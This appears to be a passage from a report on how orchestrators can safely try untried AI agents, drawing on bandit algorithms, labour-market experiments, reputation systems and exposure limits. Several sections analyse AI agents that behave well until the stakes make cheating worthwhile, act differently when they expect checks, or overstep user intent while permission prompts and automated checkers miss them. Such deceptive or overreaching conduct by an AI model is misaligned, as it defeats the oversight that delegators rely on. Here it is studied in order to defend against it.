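The ordinary bandit rules aim for a good total in the end, and a delegator may not be able to afford the early losses. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to experiment with its website but can't lose more than 10 percent of its revenue at any point. They require that after every task t,

expected successes so far ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × t

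where μ₀ is the incumbent's success rate and α is the share of its performance that the delegator is willing to risk.

The Conservative UCB algorithm first finds the agent that UCB would choose. It then makes a pessimistic estimate of total successes if that agent got the task, assuming that each newcomer succeeds at the lowest rate its results make plausible. If the estimate still meets the requirement, the agent gets the task. Otherwise, the incumbent does.

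In the annex example, an α of 0.1 means the orchestrator must average at least 0.72 successes per task. Each task the incumbent does adds 0.8 − 0.72 = 0.08 to an exploration budget. A newcomer with no record might fail every time, so each trial takes 0.72 from the budget. The orchestrator therefore has to give the incumbent nine annexes before each trial, and a tenth of the work goes to the newcomer.

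In the simplest version of the algorithm, with one newcomer and 95 percent confidence, the lower bound stays at zero until the newcomer has succeeded 26 times in a row, which would take 260 annexes. A bound designed for outcomes that are either successes or failures would rise sooner.

An alternative is to use only the incumbent until the budget can cover any later losses, then explore freely. Wu and colleagues show that this multiplies the guaranteed limit on regret by a factor proportional to 1/(αμ₀), which is 12.5 in the example. Conservative UCB instead adds to the limit an amount that grows slowly with the number of tasks, and they prove that some such addition is unavoidable. In a simulation with an incumbent at 0.5, one better agent at 0.6 and three worse ones at 0.4, Conservative UCB's average regret was eventually almost as low as that of ordinary UCB.

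The requirement applies to expected successes, so bad luck could still take the actual number below the limit. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the limit to actual results instead, which a company would want if it relied on those results to pay its bills.

### Routers that gain a new model midway

Several recent experiments add a model to a running router. In Taberner-Miller's experiment, the router first learned to choose among Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Large and Gemini-2.5-Pro. Gemini-2.5-Flash was then added with no prior. UCB alone might not have sent it any requests, because the router's uncertainty bonus was small and its estimates for the other models were already firm. The router therefore sent the new model 20 requests unconditionally before UCB took over.

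In all 80 runs, across four budgets, the router adopted a good, cheap newcomer within about 142 requests. The newcomer's share of the work settled at about 10 percent under a loose budget and 4 percent under a tight one. In another version with a bad newcomer, the router rejected it every time. The experiment didn't compare different amounts of trial work, so it doesn't establish that 20 is the right number.

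*GreenServ* held back Gemma-3-12b from its pool of 16 models until request 1,000 of 2,500. The model's share of requests settled at 20 to 25 percent after about 100 requests, without any forced trials. This is weaker evidence because it comes from a single run and the researchers chose a model they already knew did well.

In *Near-Optimal Online Deployment and Routing for Streaming LLMs*, Li and Li (2025) tested a router by replaying 36,497 queries with stored answers from 11 models. Five models were available at first, and another became available every 5,000 queries. The router could change which models were in service only every 1,000 queries, and it could keep only five at a time, so trying a new model could mean dropping one that worked.

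Their method, StageRoute, picks the five using optimistic estimates of quality and cost, then divides the queries among them within a budget. Li and Li compared it with an oracle that knew every model's true averages, a greedy rule based on quality per dollar, and random selection. StageRoute tried each newcomer and soon settled on nearly the same set as the oracle. Its regret was far lower than that of the greedy rule, which spent too little, and random selection, which went over budget.

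All these routers learned the quality of each answer almost immediately, and most of the tasks were short benchmark questions. An orchestrator that hands out week-long projects would get far fewer results to learn from, and get them later.

### Too many newcomers

A delegator may not have enough work to try every newcomer. Suppose an orchestrator has 1,000 tasks a month and uses a tenth of them for trials. If it stops testing a newcomer at the first failure or after five successes, each newcomer needs 2.3 trials on average, so the orchestrator can try about 44 newcomers a month. Trying all 10,000 agents that registered under ERC-8004 on its first day would take 19 years.

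Li and Li call this the model-discovery bottleneck. They prove that StageRoute's regret is at most roughly proportional to

√(MKT) + NT/(MK)

where T is the number of tasks, N the number of models that arrive, M the number the delegator can use at once, and K the number of times it can change them. The second part is the cost of missing good newcomers. Doubling K halves it, but increases the first part, the cost of learning about the models in use, by about 40 percent. They recommend setting K near the cube root of T. For 36,497 queries, that means a change about every 1,100, and the best interval in their tests was 1,000.

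More slots can't solve the problem completely. Li and Li also prove that if the best model keeps changing, any method can have regret proportional to T^(2/3), even when every model is always available. By the time the delegator has identified the best model, another has overtaken it. When there are too many newcomers to try, the delegator can also use the prior to decide which ones to try.

### Late, unreliable and outdated results

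Stopping at the first failure works only if the orchestrator learns of it in time. If mistakes in an annex are discovered months later, all five trials may be finished before the first result arrives. The loss from the trials then goes back up from 0.377 successes to 1.5, and the break-even point from 40 later tasks to 158. UCB would do even worse, because it would send every annex to the newcomer until a result came in. The delegator should therefore limit how many trials are awaiting results at once.

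Errors in checking also make trials less informative. Suppose the checker passes 10 percent of bad annexes and rejects 10 percent of good ones. A newcomer is then less likely to pass all five trials, and one that does has an expected success rate of 0.84 instead of 0.86. The break-even point for five fixed trials rises from 158 to about 345.

This problem affects averages less than individual judgements. Taberner-Miller used one language model to score the answers, then had two others rescore the answers to a sample of 2,000 prompts. All three judges ranked the routed models in the same order overall, but on individual prompts, each of the other two picked the same best model as the first only about half the time. Much of the disagreement was over prompts on which the models were nearly tied, so it did little harm.

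The basic rules also assume that agents stay the same. Taberner-Miller's router adapts to change by gradually giving older results less weight, so a result from 333 requests ago counts about 37 percent as much as a new one. In one test, Mistral-Large's quality fell by 18 percent while its price stayed the same. Under a moderate budget, the router cut the model's share of the work from 71 to 50 percent. When the model recovered, its share rose only to 54 percent over the next 608 requests. Agents regain work more slowly than they lose it because an agent with less work produces less evidence that it has improved.

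An agent could also change its behaviour deliberately, for example by working well until it has won the delegator's trust. Wu and colleagues analyse a version of their problem that makes no assumptions about how the newcomers' results arise. The delegator can still stay within its limit, but the upper bound on what it loses by doing so is now proportional to 1/(αμ₀)² instead of 1/(αμ₀). In the annex example, this factor is 156 instead of 12.5.

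### Rare disasters

A high success rate can hide a small chance of a very large loss. Suppose the newcomer gets 90 percent of annexes right, compared with the incumbent's 80 percent, and an ordinary failure costs $1,000. The newcomer saves $100 per annex on average. But once in 1,000 annexes it also sends a confidential design to a competitor, which costs $500,000. That averages $500 per annex, so the orchestrator would be better off with the incumbent.

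Five trials have only a 0.5 percent chance of revealing this, and there is a 74 percent chance that nothing will go wrong in the first 300 annexes. If the orchestrator counts only successes and failures, even a leak would barely change its estimate. Conservative UCB has the same weakness, because it would count the leak as one failure among many.

Measuring results in dollars is better, but it makes learning much slower. The uncertainty bonus in UCB must grow with the largest possible loss. If that loss is 500 times as large, the delegator needs 250,000 times as many tasks to estimate the average cost with the same precision. No realistic number of trials would be enough, so the delegator has to limit the possible loss in some other way before the first trial.

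## Paying for first trials that benefit other delegators

An orchestrator that buys 20 technical annexes a year has little reason to test a newcomer. In the earlier example, the trials lose an average of 0.377 successes and gain back only about 0.19 a year. But if 99 other delegators each buy 20 annexes a year and can see how the trials went, the 100 delegators gain about 19 successes a year. If a failed annex costs $1,000, the trials cost one delegator $377 and are worth about $19,000 a year to the group.

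The published result of a trial is what economists call a public good, because people can use it without paying and one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. Suppose a trial costs 5 and its result is worth 2 to each of ten delegators. The result is worth 20 in total, so the group would gain 15. But a delegator that paid for the trial alone would lose 3 while the other nine gained 2 each without doing anything, so none of the ten will run it alone.

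Delegators may all still decline to run the trial even if the result is worth more to each of them than the trial costs. Suppose the result is worth 6 and the trial costs 5. A delegator who runs the trial gains 1 for certain, while one who waits gains 6 if someone else runs it. If the ten delegators decide at the same time and all follow the same strategy, running and waiting are equally good when there is a 1 in 6 chance that at least one of the other nine runs the trial. Each delegator then has a 2 percent chance of running it, and there is an 82 percent chance that nobody does. With two delegators instead of ten, the chance that nobody runs it is 69 percent.

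*Exploration and Persuasion* (2024) describes the same behaviour among people who choose restaurants by their reviews. They would rather benefit from other people's experiments than make their own, so society may experiment too little.

### Why newcomers don't pay for their own trials

A newcomer also benefits from a successful trial because it can charge more afterwards, so it could pay for the trial itself by working for very little or even paying the client. Terviö's *Superstars and Mediocrities* (2009) analyses what happens when workers can't do this. In the model, talent shows only on the job and then becomes public knowledge. Workers can't finance the costs of production themselves. They also can't commit to long-term wages, so a client can't recover the cost of a trial by keeping a successful newcomer at a low wage.

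Suppose half of all newcomers produce 100 per job and the other half produce nothing. They can work for free but can't pay to work. A known incumbent produces 60. Since the average newcomer produces 50, a client will pay up to 10 to get the incumbent instead.

Suppose a good agent can do ten jobs before it becomes obsolete. If clients tried newcomers and kept only the good ones, every two newcomers would on average provide one wasted job and ten good ones. Those 11 jobs would be worth 1,000 in total, or 91 each, much more than the incumbent's 60. But a client that finds a good newcomer gains nothing from it. Other clients will bid the newcomer's price up to 50, which leaves its employer with 50, the same as it would expect from an untried agent working for free. The newcomer gets the whole benefit and would have paid for its first job, but it had no means to.

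Terviö concludes that firms bid too much for incumbents and try too little new talent, which leaves too many mediocre workers in the market. In *The Survival of Mediocre Superstars in the Labor Market*, Peeters, Szymanski and Terviö (2022) looked for this pattern in four decades of performance data from one such market. More than a fifth of the experienced workers that firms hired were less able than the average recent novice. Around 40 percent fell below the standard that would maximise the workforce's average ability in the long run. Replacing them with novices would have raised average ability by only 0.1 standard deviations.

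### An experiment with 952 first jobs

The best evidence that employers give too few first jobs comes from *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets* (Pallais, 2013), a working paper published in the *American Economic Review* in 2014. In 2010, Pallais invited almost 10,000 data-entry workers on oDesk, an online marketplace for freelancers, to apply for a job of up to ten hours. Her sample was the 3,767 applicants who asked for $3 an hour or less. She hired 952 of them at random to copy census records into a spreadsheet and used the other 2,815 as a control group.

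Pallais rated the workers from one to five on measures such as speed and accuracy, and matched the spread of her ratings to the usual spread on oDesk. Half the hired workers were eligible only for a coarse evaluation, which added a brief comment to the rating saying they were a pleasure to work with. The other half could receive a detailed evaluation, which also described their speed, accuracy, punctuality and ability to follow instructions. Her university's ethics committee allowed detailed comments only for workers who scored at least four. About 18 percent of those hired never did the job and got no rating, but she kept them in the results.

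The table shows what happened on oDesk in the next two months, excluding the experimental job.

| Worker's history and outcome | Not hired | Coarse evaluation | Detailed evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier oDesk job: found work | 12 percent | 30 percent | 30 percent |
| No earlier oDesk job: average earnings | $10 | $27 | $30 |
| Earlier oDesk jobs: found work | 55 percent | 53 percent | 69 percent |
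| Earlier oDesk jobs: average earnings | $121 | $101 | $187 |

One job with an ordinary rating almost tripled the earnings of inexperienced workers. It had no significant effect on experienced workers, who already had a median of four jobs on their profiles. Similarly, in the trust formula, the first outcome changes an estimate far more than the fifth. Detailed evaluations helped the experienced workers but added no significant benefit for the inexperienced ones. A marketplace that wants to help newcomers should therefore probably spend money on more first jobs before paying for longer reviews.

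The gains seem to come mainly from the published ratings. Employers could see immediately that someone had hired these workers, but the ratings appeared only nine to 11 days later. The hired workers were no more likely than the control group to find other work while they were doing the job, but they were more likely to find it in the week after the ratings appeared. The job took 7.6 hours on average, so they are also unlikely to have learned much from it.

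However, the hired workers also applied for about 24 more jobs each over two months than the control group, which averaged 26. After adjusting for the kinds of jobs and workers involved, Pallais found that the experimental job made each application only about 10 percent more likely to succeed. Much of the gain may therefore have come from workers staying in a market they would otherwise have given up on. Pallais argues that better prospects should lead workers to apply more. But a first job might help an AI agent less if it already bids for every suitable job automatically.

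Hiring a worker cost Pallais $16.64 on average. Across both groups, being hired raised a worker's earnings by about $20 after two months and $66 after six. These gains could have come at the expense of other workers, so she also estimated the effect on the whole market. She compared oDesk's 74 job categories and found that employment rose and wages fell in those where the hired workers were most active. The fall in wages fits Terviö's argument that a shortage of proven newcomers keeps incumbents' wages high.

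From this comparison, she estimated that the experiment created 950 extra hours of work a week. The table gives her figures for the following six months.

| Benefit or cost | Middle estimate | Cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' extra earnings | $52,000 | $52,000 |
| Firms' extra profit | $2,800 | $2,800 |
| Value of workers' extra time | −$24,700 | −$36,900 |
| Profit firms could have made otherwise | −$1,400 | −$2,800 |
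| Cost of the experimental jobs | −$8,000 | −$12,400 |
| Net benefit | $20,700 | $2,700 |

The middle estimate values workers' time at $1 an hour, because about half of the hired workers she later invited to apply for a job at that wage did so. The cautious estimate uses $1.49. Both estimates assign no value to the census spreadsheets and exclude any benefits after six months and any gains to firms from hiring better workers.

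The weakest part of the calculation is the 950 hours. This figure assumes that, without the experiment, the job categories would have changed in the same way apart from their existing trends. It also comes from an estimate of 0.099 (standard error 0.061), which is not clearly different from zero. The middle estimate would still show a net benefit if the true increase were 30 percent of 950 hours, but the cautious one would show a net benefit only if it were more than 80 percent. A benefit to the market is plausible, but it is not well established like the benefit to the workers hired.

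### Agencies that introduce newcomers

Some freelancers on oDesk profited from introducing newcomers. In *Landing the first job* (2016), Stanton and Thomas studied agencies on the site, usually small groups that a successful freelancer had founded. Each member's profile showed the agency's average rating, and the agency took a share of the member's earnings. The client still hired and supervised the individual worker.

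According to the 2014 discussion paper by Stanton and Thomas, inexperienced agency members were at least 75 percent more likely to find work than similar independent workers, and their first hourly wages were 20 percent higher. When workers joined an agency partway through their careers, their wage offers rose as soon as the agency's name appeared on their profiles, which suggests that the name itself made a difference. Agency members' advantage shrank as workers built their own records. Good early ratings raised independent workers' wages by 10 percent but agency members' wages by only 3 percent, presumably because clients already expected agency members to be good.

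Agencies could recover the cost of finding good newcomers because oDesk let them remove the ratings a member had earned with them. A member who left could lose those ratings, and over 97 percent of memberships lasted for the worker's whole career on the site. The agency's own average permanently included every member's ratings, so accepting bad workers would lower it. Being able to remove ratings also gave agencies considerable power over workers who wanted to leave.

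It would also be hard to expand. Agency founders could often judge recruits without a trial because they knew them from university or earlier work, but this only worked for people they knew. An operator with several well-rated AI agents could similarly vouch for a new one it had built, but it would not have the knowledge to vouch for a stranger's agent.

### Discounts, subsidies and reserved work

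The simplest remedy is a discount from the newcomer, but this may not be enough when failure is expensive. In the translation example, the incumbent's expected cost is $150 if a failure costs $1,000. With a prior of 0.5, the newcomer's expected cost is $500 before its fee, so to match the incumbent it would have to pay the orchestrator $350 for the job. If a failure costs only $100, the incumbent's expected cost is $105, and the newcomer can match it by charging $55.

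Low prices can also drive away the best candidates. Pallais cites an argument by the economist Andrew Weiss that the most able workers leave first when wages fall, because they have better alternatives. Something similar could happen with AI agents, because an operator using an expensive, capable model loses more on every free job than one using a cheap model.

A platform could instead subsidise the trial. In the example with ten delegators, a subsidy above 3 makes the trial worthwhile for whoever runs it, and a fee of just over 0.30 from each delegator would cover it. However, a delegator might then hire a newcomer just to collect the subsidy, give it trivial work and report nothing useful. Since the workers in Pallais's experiment benefited only once their ratings appeared, the platform should pay for a published evaluation rather than for the hire.

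The platform also has to choose whom to subsidise. Paying $16.64 for one job from each of the 10,000 agents that registered under ERC-8004 on its first day would cost $166,400, and most ERC-8004 registrations are placeholders. The platform should therefore use cheap screening before it pays for trials. Pallais suggests simulated work designed to measure diligence as well as skill, which would take little of a manager's time. Skill certificates provide part of this screening.

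Delegators could also agree to reserve some of their work for newcomers. If each of the ten runs one trial in turn, each pays 5 and receives ten results worth 2, for a gain of 15. But a member that skips its turn pays nothing and still gets nine results, for a gain of 18. The agreement therefore needs a platform that can enforce it or withhold results from members that don't contribute. Even then, members may reserve their least important work, which gives little evidence of how a newcomer would handle a difficult contract.

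### Steering some delegators towards untried agents

A platform that sees everyone's results may not need to pay delegators to get them to try newcomers. According to *Bayesian Exploration* (2016), Kremer, Mansour and Perry began the study of this idea in 2014. They modelled users who arrive one at a time and choose between two options, and found the best policy when each option always gives the same result.

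Suppose agent A's work is equally likely to be worth 30 or 90, and agent B's is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. A's average is 60 and B's is 50, so the first user chooses A. The platform sees the result but doesn't publish it. If A's work was worth 30, the platform recommends B to the second user. If it was worth 90, the platform still recommends B half the time.

A second user who gets a recommendation for B can't tell which case applies. There is a 2 in 3 chance that A is worth 30 and a 1 in 3 chance that it is worth 90, so A's expected value is now 50, the same as B's, and the user has no reason to refuse. If the platform had published a result of 90, nobody would have tried B, even though B might be worth 100. When A is worth 90, the second user gets 40 less on average by trying B, but each later user gains 5 on average, so the trial benefits users as a whole if more than eight users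 follow.

The method depends on the platform knowing something that users don't. It can't help the newcomer in the translation example, because everyone can see the incumbent's 400 rated jobs. Users must also believe that the platform is acting in their interest, which is doubtful if it earns more when they choose certain agents. Some users unknowingly get a worse option for the benefit of others, which may be acceptable for a restaurant recommendation but much less so for a contract on which a mistake costs $1,000.

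### When one delegator can pay for the trials

An orchestrator doesn't need these arrangements if it does enough of the relevant work itself. If one orchestrator did the work of all ten delegators in the example, it would pay 5 for a result worth 20. An orchestrator with only part of the work would still run the trial if it received more than a quarter of the total benefit.

Even an orchestrator with many tasks may gain little from a trial if a successful newcomer can immediately raise its price. The orchestrator can avoid this by agreeing on a price for later work before the trial, or by keeping the results private so that competitors don't bid for the agent. But if the results are private, other delegators learn nothing from them. Being large also doesn't help a company if each department chooses agents from its own budget and ignores the benefit to other departments.

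### Sharing results between AI agents

Smaller delegators can pool their results. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) presents Cairn, a service where AI agents can look up a tool, data source or other agent before using it and rate it afterwards. Cairn automates rating because older rating systems for web services lacked raters. In the coding agent Claude Code, a small language model can judge the result of each tool call and submit a score.

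This makes a result easy to report, but it doesn't fund the trial that produced it. Anyone can read Cairn's ratings without contributing, so a delegator can still wait for others to run the first trials.

Cairn's scoring is cautious about anything with few ratings. It first applies the trust formula, with a prior of 0.5, to get a mean, μ, from the ratings. It then calculates

confidence = n / (n + 3)

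score = confidence × μ + (1 − confidence) × 0.5

where n is the number of ratings, adjusted for their age and the strength of their evidence. An unrated agent has a score of 0.5 and a confidence of zero, which distinguishes it from an agent with many mixed ratings. A single rating of zero lowers the score only to 0.458, so one malicious or mistaken report does little damage.

Cairn doesn't recommend agents with a confidence below 0.3. A newcomer needs two fresh, full-weight ratings to reach that level, and a rating loses half its weight every three days. Without new ratings, an agent with two ratings from today would drop out in about two days, and one with 400 would drop out in 25 days. That seems much too fast for work such as contract translation, where a delegator may not discover a mistake for months.

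Chard and colleagues tested the scoring in simulations with dishonest agents. When all raters were truthful, the scores of unreliable agents differed from their true success rates by only 0.017 on average. When some agents gave every other agent a zero, the system wrongly flagged almost no honest agents as long as these agents were a clear minority, but it failed abruptly as their share approached half of the raters. An attacker may be able to reach that share with fake identities, which is one reason public feedback alone is not enough. Xiong and colleagues note that the ERC-8004 registry leaves both scoring and protection against such attacks to outside systems.

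Other simulated agents worked well at first and then began to fail. Cairn detected 95 percent of them within the simulated period. But their bad ratings faded once they stopped getting work, so delegators tried them again and had to rediscover that they were unreliable.

The simulations also compared how well the system identified liars under different ways of choosing agents. The measure was F1, which is 1 when the system flags every liar and nobody else. Choosing agents at random gave an F1 of 1.00, and choosing them with probability proportional to their scores gave 0.94. When delegators used only agents with a score of at least 0.5 and a confidence of at least 0.2, F1 fell to 0.07, because suspected liars got no more work and the evidence against them stopped growing. This filter also excludes unrated agents, since their confidence is zero.

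Choosing agents in proportion to their scores is better for the group but worse for the delegator that does it. Suppose it chooses between an agent with a score of 0.9 and an unrated one, and both agents' scores match their true success rates. The unrated agent gets 36 percent of the work, and the delegator loses about 14 successes in every 100 tasks. A delegator that filters strictly avoids that loss and can still read the ratings from other delegators' trials.

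## Limiting what is at stake in the first tasks

The delegator suffers the damage if a new agent does a job badly, no matter who pays for the trial. It can limit that damage by limiting its exposure, which is the most it can lose if one delegated task goes wrong. Exposure has little to do with the price of the task. A $60 translation of a German text can expose the delegator to a $500,000 loss if the text contains a confidential design and the agent can send it to a competitor.

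If little enough is at stake, a delegator can bear the loss when a task fails, so it can try an agent that it has hardly any reason to trust. Rules for choosing which agent to try can't provide this protection on their own.

### Graduated authority

Tomašev and colleagues propose graduated authority, in which an agent's freedom depends on how much the delegator trusts it. The delegator would place strict constraints on an agent it trusts little, such as a cap on the value of its transactions and mandatory oversight, and would let an agent with a strong reputation work with little intervention. Junior doctors similarly do more without supervision as their training goes on.

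The paper also describes tasks by eleven characteristics, including reversibility, duration and the amount of sensitive context they need. Several of these suggest ways to keep a first task small. The table shows how six controls would apply to the untried translator.

| Control | First task | After a good record |
|---|---|---|
| Task value | One short annex | A whole supply contract |
| Reversibility | A draft that a lawyer reads before anyone uses it | Text that goes straight to the supplier |
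| Data and tools | The annex alone, with no access to email | The contract file and the company glossary |
| Duration | Access that expires when the job ends | Standing access |
| Right to sub-delegate | None | Sub-agents with narrower permissions |
| Checking | Every clause | A random sample |

Making the first tasks reversible is often the most useful way to limit what is at stake. The orchestrator can turn many irreversible jobs into reversible ones by keeping the last step for itself. For example, if the new agent drafts an email to a supplier and the orchestrator sends it, the orchestrator can delete a bad draft before the supplier reads it.

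A delegator can limit access to part of a resource. Tomašev and colleagues suggest, for example, read-only access to particular rows of a database. For high-stakes work, they would grant permissions only while the task is running. If an untried agent delegates part of its task, it exposes the original delegator to agents that the delegator hasn't checked. It should therefore pass on only the permissions that the sub-task requires.

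### A schedule for raising the limit

Graduated authority is a principle, and a delegator still has to decide how large the first task may be and how fast the limit should rise. One way is to fix the expected loss it will accept on each task. If the delegator begins with a prior of 0.5, the trust formula puts the chance of failure after k clean tasks at 1/(k + 2). With a budget of $10 per task,

exposure limit = 10 × (k + 2)

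If the expected loss on a task is capped at $10, the first task may put $20 at risk, because its chance of failure is one in two. After eight tasks without a failure, the chance is one in ten and the limit is $100.

A failure should lower the limit. After r successes and s failures, the estimated chance of failure is (s + 1)/(r + s + 2), and the limit is $10 divided by that chance.

| Record | Estimated chance of failure | Exposure limit |
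|---|---|---|
| No tasks | 50 percent | $20 |
| 3 clean | 20 percent | $50 |
| 8 clean | 10 percent | $100 |
| 8 clean, 1 failed | 18 percent | $55 |
| 17 clean, 1 failed | 10 percent | $100 |
| 98 clean | 1 percent | $1,000 |

One failure after eight clean tasks cuts the limit by almost half, and the agent needs nine more clean tasks to get back to $100. The cut is larger if the delegator started from a higher prior. With the newcomer's prior of 0.85, based on the stereotype in the earlier example, the limit would be $67 on the first task and $333 after eight clean ones. A failure would then reduce it to $85, because the failure is evidence that the stereotype was wrong about this agent.

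A budget of $10 is strict. The incumbent fails on 5 percent of contracts, so the orchestrator already accepts an expected loss of $50 when it gives the incumbent a contract where a mistake costs $1,000. With the same $50 budget, the newcomer's first task could risk $100, and it could have a $1,000 contract after 18 clean tasks.

The schedule works only if "clean" means that someone has checked the result. The schedule also has to cover all the work in progress, because ten annexes at $20 each put $200 at risk if the newcomer receives them all before the first result comes back.

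The formula treats a mistranslated date and a leaked document as the same kind of failure, but a sensible delegator would respond to them differently. Tomašev and colleagues propose automatic circuit breakers for suspicious behaviour, which would immediately cancel an agent's permissions and those of any agents it had passed work to. After an ordinary mistake, the delegator could withdraw only the permission that led to it. For example, one developer interviewed for *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) took away his coding agent's permission to write files after it repeatedly made changes he hadn't intended.

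### Agents that wait for bigger stakes

The schedule assumes that an agent has a fixed chance of failure, which its record gradually reveals. An agent that plans to cheat doesn't fit this assumption, because it can work honestly while there is little to gain and build a clean record that raises the limit until cheating is worthwhile.

In *Starting small and renegotiation*, Watson (1999) analyses this problem in a long-term partnership where neither side knows whether the other is trustworthy. The partners jointly set the stakes, and each decides over time whether to cooperate or betray the other. In the equilibrium Watson studies, the partners start small. In *Starting Small and Commitment*, Watson (2002) examines the most efficient equilibria and finds that the stakes generally grow over time and that good and bad partners soon reveal themselves. Two good partners can reach cooperation however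 pessimistic they are about each other at first, so a low prior needn't shut out an untried agent if the first task can be small enough.

Stakes can rise only while future honest work is worth more to the agent than cheating now. Suppose a new agent makes a $20 profit on each honest job, and after each job there is a 95 percent chance of another. Its expected profit from future jobs is 20 × 0.95/0.05, or $380. If cheating would gain it the full amount at stake and end the relationship, honesty pays only while that amount is below $380.

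The $10 schedule reaches that point after 36 clean tasks. A calculating agent would gain more by waiting, because the limit keeps rising, and would gain most by cheating after about 55 clean tasks, when the limit is $570. By then, the estimated chance of failure under the schedule is below 2 percent.

The orchestrator should therefore cap what is at stake at the lower of two limits. The first is based on the agent's record, and the second on what the agent would lose by cheating. More clean tasks don't raise the second limit by themselves, but paying the agent more can. An extra $10 of profit on each job makes future jobs worth $190 more to the agent, which raises the second limit from $380 to $570.

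The second limit also depends on detection. If the orchestrator would notice only a quarter of betrayals, cheating costs the agent an average of $95 in lost work, so the limit falls to $95. The limit falls to zero on a job the agent knows is its last. An agent that can return under a new name also loses less by cheating, which is one reason to ask for a deposit.

For most current AI agents, the operator probably makes this calculation, and it could swap the model or change the model's instructions once the limit was high enough. The orchestrator doesn't know the operator's profit or plans, so it has to guess the second limit and should guess low.

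Bad partners reveal themselves quickly in the efficient equilibria of Watson's 2002 paper, but not under the strong renegotiation condition of his 1999 paper. This seems to be an argument for fixing the schedule before the first task and not letting an operator negotiate a higher limit after a few good results.

### Easy tasks and supervised tasks

Even an honest agent's record can mislead, because low-value tasks are often easy. Suppose a newcomer gets 95 percent of short annexes right. In the Rasch model, its success rate on a task three units harder is 49 percent. It has a 66 percent chance of completing eight short annexes without a mistake. Under the schedule, it then qualifies for a $100 task. If that task is that much harder, the expected loss is $51 instead of $10.

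The delegator can avoid this by choosing first tasks that are difficult but have limited consequences. The orchestrator could give the newcomer the hardest clause in the contract and have a lawyer read the translation before anyone relies on it. It should also keep a separate limit for each kind of work, so that success with annexes doesn't raise the limit for negotiations.

A record built up under close supervision may reflect the supervisor's work as well as the agent's. Suppose a new agent makes a serious mistake in 20 percent of contracts and a lawyer corrects nine in ten of those mistakes, so that only 2 percent of the finished contracts are bad. If the orchestrator takes 2 percent as the agent's failure rate and stops using the lawyer, the share of bad contracts rises to 20 percent. The orchestrator should instead record the quality of the agent's work before any corrections.

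An agent may also behave differently when it expects its work to be checked. To find out, the delegator can check a random sample of finished jobs without telling the agent which ones. It makes sense to reduce supervision and raise the value of tasks at different times, because doing both at once raises the stakes while making problems harder to notice.

### How people widen permissions in practice

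People give AI agents more freedom as they gain experience with them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from late 2025 to early 2026. Claude Code then asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent.

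The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but automatic approval may also have risen partly because people eventually changed a default setting, or because users who had bad experiences left and the more trusting ones remained.

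Claude Code's longest stretches of working alone have also grown. The longest turn in a thousand lasted under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 and over 45 minutes by early January, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds. The increase was smooth across new model releases, which suggests that it came partly from people's willingness to let the agent run.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of these, 57 percent were more willing to grant a permission when they trusted the tool or its vendor from experience or reputation. Almost all respondents were more willing to grant read-only access, and 82 percent were more willing to grant permissions in an isolated environment.

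But a third said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and this is hard to tell apart from growing trust. In Anthropic's data, users who have clicked "approve" 50 times without reading would appear to grant more autonomy, just like users who have watched an agent delete the right files 50 times. Only the second group has learned something about the agent that gives them some reason to stop checking.

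In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) found little sign that developers adjust an agent's autonomy to the task. They asked 203 developers how much autonomy they gave coding agents in 11 activities, from planning to testing. Differences between developers explained 28 percent of the variation in the answers, while differences between activities explained only 2 percent. Developers who gave agents more autonomy didn't use more safeguards, and they tended to approve actions without close review more often. Developers working on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm were also more likely than others to approve most types of action without close review.

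These are self-reports from a sample that doesn't represent developers in general, and the survey can't establish causation. Even so, the pattern is far from graduated authority, in which an agent's freedom depends on its record and the possible loss. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to grant more autonomy, more than half of the answers described agents whose actions were bounded, observable or reversible.

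### The cost of checking

Closely supervising every first task is expensive. If a task puts $20 at risk and has a 50 percent chance of failure, even a perfect check prevents an average loss of only $10, so it is hard to justify a lawyer's time except for what the check reveals about the agent. If a contract puts $1,000 at risk, the same check would prevent an average loss of $500.

A good check also lets the delegator risk more on the first task. If the check catches 90 percent of failures before they do harm, an untried agent's chance of causing a loss falls from 50 to 5 percent, and a delegator who accepts an expected loss of $10 can put $200 at stake instead of $20.

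Human approval is often a weak safeguard. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most prompts are probably for safe commands, so the rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6 percent of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

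With a check that catches 13.6 percent of failures, the first exposure could rise from $20 to $23. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer whose own files are at risk. But developers report similar habits. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64 percent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 61 percent of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code.

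Tomašev and colleagues warn that overseers who receive too many requests may start approving them by default, and suggest asking for approval only at uncertain or critical steps. Anthropic's data support this to some extent, since users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. A delegator might therefore learn more by asking a person to review one plan than by asking them to review 50 commands.

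Letting users write the rules in advance may not be enough. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. The participants' own rules blocked fewer overreaching actions than either approval of each action or automated review. The participants had set most of their rules to "ask", which sent the decision back to them.

Automated checkers don't get tired, but they still miss some dangerous actions. Anthropic's checker, a language model that checks each action before it happens, blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the test with paid testers, though Anthropic was testing its own product. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier evaluation in which the checker missed 17 percent of 52 real actions where an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate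 could be from about 9 to 30 percent. In many of the misses, the checker identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

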